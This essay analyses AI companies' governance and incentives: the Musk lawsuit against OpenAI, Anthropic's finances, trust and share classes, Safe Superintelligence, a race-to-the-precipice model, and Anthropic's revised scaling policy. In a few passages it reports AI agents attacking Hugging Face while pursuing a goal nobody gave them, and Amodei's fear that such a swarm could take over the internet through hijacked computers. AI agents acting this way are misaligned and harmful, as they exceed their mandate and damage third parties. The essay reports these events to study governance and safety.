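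The jury never ruled on any of that. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he filed his federal case in August 2024, so the limit reached back only to August 2021. OpenAI argued that the important events were public by 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until the later Microsoft investment. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

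The jury answered only the questions about timing. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was therefore wrong to say afterwards that it had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise, or whether a donor can bring this kind of case. Under the usual legal rule, state authorities enforce charitable trusts, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit.

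Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He faces a difficult appeal, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

The outcome is a problem for anyone who hopes that courts will hold a project to its purpose, because missions drift gradually and a time limit on lawsuits favors people who object early. A donor who had sued over the capped-profit arm in 2019 would have been told that little had changed, since the charity was still in charge and investors' returns were capped. But if donors wait until the change is obvious, a court may count the time limit from the first step and find that they sued too late.

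### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic did not start as a charity, and its finances are much stronger than OpenAI's were in 2025. By late October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but almost none of that was money spent. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

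Mowshowitz calls the company profitable. He gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, of which 11 per cent was adjusted operating profit. But he puts its commitments to pay for compute at roughly $800 billion, and expects it to need more.

| Sum | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's gifts to OpenAI | $38 million or $44 million | Donations |
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | Investment |
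| Safe Superintelligence's three funding rounds | About $8 billion | Investment |
| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | $34 billion | One year's costs |
| Anthropic's cash, October 2026 | $131 billion | Money in hand |
| Anthropic's compute commitments, October 2026 | Roughly $800 billion | Future spending |
| OpenAI's valuation, May 2026 | $852 billion | Price investors put on the company |

In the last two rows, the valuation is not money the company can spend, and Anthropic's commitments fall due over many years. Even so, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate and about six times Anthropic's cash in October. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors.

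This matters for the third test of survival, whether a project can act on its purpose even when doing so hurts it. If Anthropic paused for two weeks, as OpenAI did with some of its training in July, and left the SpaceX machines idle, it would still owe nearly $600 million for that time on that contract alone. A company with $131 billion could easily afford this, and could afford a much longer pause too. But it might not be able to afford a pause long enough to stop its growth, because it signed its contracts expecting to grow.

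Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its filing that it is a public benefit corporation, so nobody who buys its shares can complain of being misled. But Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the building of better AI. He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A company that needs this process for its business will find it hard to stop, even though the founders of these projects expected this stage to be the most dangerous.

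### Safe Superintelligence: investors but no product

If selling products bends a project's purpose, a project could try to take investors' money and sell nothing until the work is done. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest test of this idea. Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross launched it in June 2024, as Hetzner reported. Investors valued the company at $5 billion that September, when it raised its first $1 billion. By February 2025 it was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of more than $30 billion, with no revenue, according to Fortune (2025). It raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

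Safe Superintelligence's largest investment came from Nvidia in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the sum, but FutureSearch and Globes both put it at about $5 billion, and Globes expects much of it to return to Nvidia through purchases of its processors. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), Safe Superintelligence said its research was now "worth scaling" and the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year.

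Safe Superintelligence also gave up some of its secrecy for the deal. Sutskever's company had kept its research from nearly everyone for two years, but Nvidia, which could supply the chips, says it entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to that research (Nvidia, 2026).

The company still states its original goal, and Gross is the only founder to have left. But Sutskever, who took over as chief executive after Gross left, said in November 2025 that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would probably involve "gradual release", so that the world could see powerful AI before the process ended. This softens the original plan, though the reason he gave was safety, not sales. The language model that one investor had expected in August 2026 did not appear, and by 25 November the company had released no model, product or paper.

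FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) gives SSI's large reserves as a reason to think it can ignore commercial pressure. But another FutureSearch forecast puts the chance of some public release by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, partly because of growing investor pressure. Both could be right, since SSI may become less able to ignore that pressure as its reserves run down.

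Safe Superintelligence is evidence so far that a project can take investors' money without quickly being forced to sell something. It has held out for more than two years, even though some backers have reportedly asked for progress. But it has only about 50 employees and has not yet tried to work at the scale of its rivals. The $8 billion it has raised would have covered OpenAI's 2025 costs for less than three months. FutureSearch's central forecast is that it will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, whereas Anthropic's deal with Amazon alone covers up to 5 gigawatts. If Sutskever's research needs machines on that larger scale, he will have to raise far more money from investors, who will be able to ask for a product in return.

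### Has the money changed the purpose or only the means?

OpenAI's leaders say they changed only how they pursue the mission, and their case is better than critics usually allow. A non-profit that began with tens of millions of dollars now owns about a quarter of a company valued at $852 billion, a stake worth roughly $220 billion on paper. If its purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, it now has far more resources for doing so. A project that had refused investors in 2019 might have kept its charter intact but had no say in how anyone built advanced AI, which is roughly MIRI's position.

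The problem with this defence is that you can give up a means when it stops serving the end. In 2025 OpenAI was spending more than two and a half times what it earned, so it could not have given up its revenue and its investors without shrinking enormously. Its leaders may have wanted exactly what they wanted in 2015, but they were running a company that could not go long without new money, which gave them a strong incentive to conclude that the next product was good for humanity. Brockman's $30 billion gives him a personal reason to conclude the same, although someone that rich could also afford to lose money by disagreeing.

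OpenAI's removal of the caps on investors' profits is the best evidence that its purpose changed as well as its means. The caps set out in writing how much investors should get before everyone else did. If Musk is right, OpenAI removed them because a funder wanted better terms. OpenAI could reply that the charity is better off with a quarter of a huge company than with a claim on profits above caps that might never be reached. That may be true financially, but the purpose was also about who would benefit if AGI turned out to be worth more than any ordinary business, which is when the caps would have mattered most.

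OpenAI's pauses in 2026, however, suggest that a heavily funded company can still give something up. The evidence shows more clearly that money has made the founders' aims harder to act on, but not that it has replaced those aims at any of these companies. If OpenAI had stopped its work in 2016, it would have disappointed some researchers and angered one donor. Anthropic would now have to stop with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts outstanding, and those contracts have grown along with the abilities of the models it might need to stop building.

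## Can a company's legal structure protect its mission?

A project that needs investors can limit their power in its founding documents before it takes their money. DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power after selling it the company in 2014. They spent years asking for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One proposal was a legal form that non-profit groups use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving.

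OpenAI and Anthropic both gave power to mission guardians, people who can put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. Both companies are now Delaware public benefit corporations.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders. The main effect of Anthropic's legal form is therefore to protect directors who give up some profit for the mission.

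Delaware's public benefit corporation statute allows directors to give up profit for the company's mission, but does much less to require it. A decision about how to balance the two is lawful if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Suppose a further safety test would delay a model by three months and cost billions of dollars in sales. The directors could order the test for humanity's sake, or skip it on the grounds that people would benefit from having the model sooner and that the revenue would pay for later safety research. A court would probably accept either decision.

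Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, even though the public is supposed to benefit. Those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for a rich stockholder to bring a case, but no easier to win it. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not send the report to anyone else.

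Anthropic saw this weakness when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It wrote that the corporate form lets directors balance public and private interests, but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders or align their incentives with the public's. That is a good reason to add guardians, but the harder problem is what they can do when nearly everyone else in the company disagrees with them.

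### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI's non-profit board had very strong powers on paper. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the original design as a non-profit parent with undisputed control of the business and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. The non-profit's directors chose their own successors and investors could not dismiss them, so the board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent.

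OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He returned four days after the firing, and all but one of the original directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later left to start their own companies.

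People still disagree about why OpenAI's directors tried to remove the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that an independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. If the review is right, the crisis showed that the directors could not remove a popular chief executive, but it did not test whether they would stop a dangerous product.

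The board might have kept more of its staff if it had been able to point to a specific danger. But its basic problem would have been the same, because the company's value lay mostly in people who could resign and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If the staff had left, the directors would still have had their legal powers, but the organisation could no longer have built anything.

### The terms of October 2025

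In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure, and critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The resulting settlement gives the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, more control than OpenAI first proposed. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that under earlier proposals the non-profit would mainly have handed out charitable grants.

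The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, and it can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. The arrangement also gives state officials a role in holding OpenAI to its purpose, while the ordinary duty relies on stockholders for enforcement.

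The weakness is that the Foundation's directors are mostly the same people as the company directors they are supposed to oversee. When Fried and Reiter wrote, the Foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. Aprill said of directors in that position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

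The committee also does not make the ordinary release decisions. An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule a chief executive whom the board failed to remove in 2023. But its power is narrower and clearer than the one the board used then. The committee could hold back one model without dismissing anybody, and staff would have less reason to walk out over a delay than over the loss of their leader.

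The settlement may not be permanent. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. They could refuse, but they would be turning down one of the most valuable companies in the country.

### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be too weak. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also be too bold and cause "double trouble", in which they harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Guardians choose themselves and answer to nobody, and benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to design a pay scheme that rewards them for achieving it. Fried and Reiter find only three companies that have ever had guardians who could override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with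 profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures.

Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it a board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them. The other nine elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to be removed. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and its brand's integrity, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

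Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. The directors say Unilever agreed not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after they objected in 2008. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They objected to the ice cream being sold in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the firm lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

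The directors of Ben & Jerry's campaigned to end sales of its ice cream in Israel and the territories. Their campaign led Unilever, which owned the company, to override them in 2022 and give Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee, everything he needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, so the board can no longer harm Unilever.

Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason for some caution about its account of the case. The case also suggests a different lesson from the one Fried and Reiter stress. The directors could announce a boycott but could not carry it out, because Unilever ran the business. They might have ended the sales if they had had more power, or never started the fight if they had had less. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside the directors'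 mandate, since the social mission had covered matters such as sustainability and farming, and the company's articles described it as nonpartisan. An AI company's guardians would find it much harder to overstep a mandate as wide as the good of humanity, or at least to know when they had.

The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" because safety-minded researchers left, but some of them might have left anyway. Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, has the same kind of mission, so his departure is not obviously a loss for safety. The investors nearly lost everything, but OpenAI later became vastly more valuable.

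Foundations and trusts control many successful companies, but the usual examples are weak evidence against Fried and Reiter's pessimism because they involve little conflict between mission and investors. A trust controls the Hershey Company and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, but the controlling body's mission fits closely with what those investors want. The Hershey Trust, for instance, supports a school and has more to spend on it when chocolate sells well. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia avoid the conflict because they have mission-driven owners and no outside investors. An AI company's guardians, by contrast, may have to tell investors who have put in billions of dollars that the company will not sell its best product.

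Fried and Reiter therefore think Anthropic's founders were wise to include a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect the threat alone to keep the trustees from acting rashly. But they admit that guardians whom investors can dismiss are more likely to do too little for the mission. Their advice is mainly for investors. They say they do not know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's investors could dismiss its guardians too, and they warn regulators not to rely on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily.

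The events of 2023 cast doubt on how much such a switch adds. OpenAI's investors had no legal way to dismiss the board, yet they and the staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in four days. A formal override might have made the reversal calmer, and might have discouraged the directors from firing him in the first place, but it would hardly have changed which side prevailed.

### Can guardians do too little?

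*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, raises the opposite worry. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies lose their good intentions. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution, but one vote will not decide the sale, so nobody feels responsible and they all take the money. The directors expect this, so they make the company dirtier themselves to prevent a takeover and keep their jobs.

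Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or by setting up a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. The Harvard article argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because the main pressure for profit at an AI company comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who also have a large stake in the company's future profits. Scarce researchers paid partly in shares fit this description, as does Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. They don't need votes to get their way, because each can withhold something the company cannot replace.

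On this account, OpenAI's crisis is evidence that guardians yield, whereas Fried and Reiter use it as evidence that guardians overreach. Both readings can be true, because the directors first acted boldly and then lost. They also reinforce each other, because any director who remembers 2023 has a good reason not to repeat it. To outsiders, a board that avoids confrontation for that reason will look just like one that has given in to commercial pressure.

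The Harvard article probably makes employees sound too single-minded. Employees who own shares can still care about safety, as their call for caution in July 2026 suggests. They may have more influence than anyone else inside these companies, but they may not always use it for the same ends. A structure that depends on them could therefore protect the mission in some disputes and defeat it in others.

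### Anthropic's Trust before the offering

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has existed since 2023. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the company's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

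The Trust works by choosing directors, and it took a while to appoint a majority of the board. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Jay Kreps, one of the four Trust appointees, resigned in May and that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by preferred stockholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

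For about five months, the body meant to check Anthropic's management could have lost a tied vote to the company's chief executive. This was possible because the trustees left a seat empty even though they had the power to fill it, not because of a legal defect.

The rules for overruling the Trust are less clear. Its designers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that there were three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on one. Or a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. The designers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

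That is a sensible design, because it makes the Trust harder to remove just when it matters most. But outsiders could not check how high the threshold was. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation, where converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's own consent. The override is presumably in the trust agreement, but Anthropic had not published that or a separate voting agreement that might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Investors could at least ask to see these documents before buying, but members of the public, whose interests the Trust exists to protect, had no way to check them.

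### Who can overrule whom now

Anthropic's move to the stock market in November 2026 changed the balance of power more than the Trust's unchanged role suggests. Its filing of 26 October sets out five classes of stock:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N is the nearly voteless stock for business partners, among them Amazon and Google. It has the same financial rights as Class A.
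- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Trust and elects a majority of the directors. It has no other general voting rights.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, and they can vote it only on certain limited matters.

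The Class T, F and E shares carry no right to the company's profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the percentages can mislead, because the Trust and the founders decide different votes. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, whatever the other stockholders want. The founders choose the other three and decide almost everything else that goes to a stockholder vote.

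According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders would keep their 50.1 per cent of the votes even if the company issued new stock or they gave away nearly all their ordinary shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in Anthropic. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes, so the public's votes would then count. The founders' control ends once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

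In September, shortly before the offering, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

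| Decision | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The Trust | The Trust |
| Electing the other three | Common stockholders chose two, preferred stockholders one | The founders |
| Other general stockholder votes | Stockholders | The founders, with 50.1 per cent |
| Overruling the Trust | A supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |

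Fried and Reiter, writing in May, valued the kill switch because investors could use it to discipline the guardians. If Mowshowitz is right, outside stockholders can no longer use it to overrule the Trust unless the founders join them, because they now have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no longer have a director of their own. This should make the mission safer from investors who want faster profits. It also leaves people who buy Anthropic's shares with less of the protection that Fried and Reiter recommended, so they must rely on the founders' judgement instead.

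The mission is no safer from the founders. Suppose the trustees decide that a new model is too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagrees. They cannot forbid the release, because the filing gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management. But they can appoint four directors who share their view, and those directors can outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss him. The founders could then overrule the Trust if enough employees voted with them. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, which Anthropic's founders and employees would not need to do.

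That may be less destructive than another mass threat to quit, and it lets employees who side with the trustees protect them by withholding their votes. But many of those employees own shares whose value could fall if the model stayed unreleased. The founders' pledges reduce their financial motive but don't remove it, because a fifth of each founder's holding is still a fortune. The founders' goals for Anthropic will probably matter more than the money, and those goals may be good. But the Trust would then constrain Anthropic's leaders mainly for as long as they or their staff were willing to accept it.

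The Trust is also slower, at least on paper, than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release directly. Anthropic must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but the Trust then has to work through directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a rule, the directors would need to learn of the problem and intervene before the launch.

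Much then depends on whether the trustees could recognise the danger. Four of the five seats were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helps advise the government on national security. They are distinguished and independent, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. It might handle fraud, a succession crisis or a reckless chief executive well, yet still need Anthropic's own researchers to tell it that a model was unsafe.

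## Can a careful project keep up with its rivals?

If Anthropic's trustees learn in time that a new model is unsafe and the directors hold it back, OpenAI, Google or another rival might still release something just as dangerous a few weeks later. Leaders who expect this have a reason to cut their own project's precautions, even if they care deeply about safety.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

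Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. For n teams, the answer depends on what they know:

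- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

Take two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, where the first has a capability of 0.8 and the second 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety of 0.5. The first team wins with a score of 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.4 and 0.3, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. If both know both capabilities, the second team would drop all its precautions to score 0.6, so the first can choose a safety of no more than 0.2, its lead in capability.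 The first team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. With µ = 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
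| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams raise the risk partly because each has less reason to be careful. A team's low safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and when five equally ignorant teams compete, each wins only a fifth of the time. When every team knows everything, adding teams also makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Hostility raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Knowledge raises it because a team that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions, whereas an ignorant team has to set them for the average case.

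These findings have exceptions. When enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the last row shows. Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

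Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model, including that every team is equally hostile to every other and that teams jump straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. Other omissions matter more here. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any team had won the race. Governments can't intervene and teams can't make binding promises, though the paper does suggest agreements and mergers as ways to escape the equilibrium. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety could help a team win.

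### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for competing at all depends on that last assumption being wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to spread them. The company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry.

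Amodei's main example of a market-like force is hiring. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This fits the evidence that scarce staff have unusual power over AI companies, but Amodei is the only source for it here and is not neutral.

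The evidence is better for the effect of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, also calls the policy a likely catalyst. But a company loses much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a large sacrifice.

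Every careful entrant is also another competitor. In most versions of the race model, founding Anthropic would have made a disaster more likely, unless the company also made its rivals safer or less hostile. Amodei admits "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. The safety gains don't justify the faster race to superintelligence if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei also says that a company can raise others' standards to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for being in front.

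Anthropic joined the AI race to make it safer, but it has sped up and is now one of the main reasons to worry about the race's speed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluator METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Nobody can say how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic, so the net effect of its entry is unknown.

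### What Anthropic promised about pausing

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed Anthropic to a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The last version before the revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

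The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company no longer has to meet a standard before it can continue. Instead, it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that are explicitly not hard commitments.

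Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
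| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous position in the race model. However, it must get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if its case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers already pose. This requirement involves more people in the decision but doesn't specify what the decision should be.

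Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place,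 since a RAND report had found that the highest level of protection against theft by states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

That last decision was honest, and the argument about careless rivals is serious. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence alone cannot justify withdrawing it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The LessWrong post had argued earlier that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since,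 but the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published seven months after the February revision, Anthropic's chief executive called for everyone to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

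Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. "Pacing" means giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to check it, rather than stopping development.

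The September plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The second is for developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

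In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned this into five principles for an American law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
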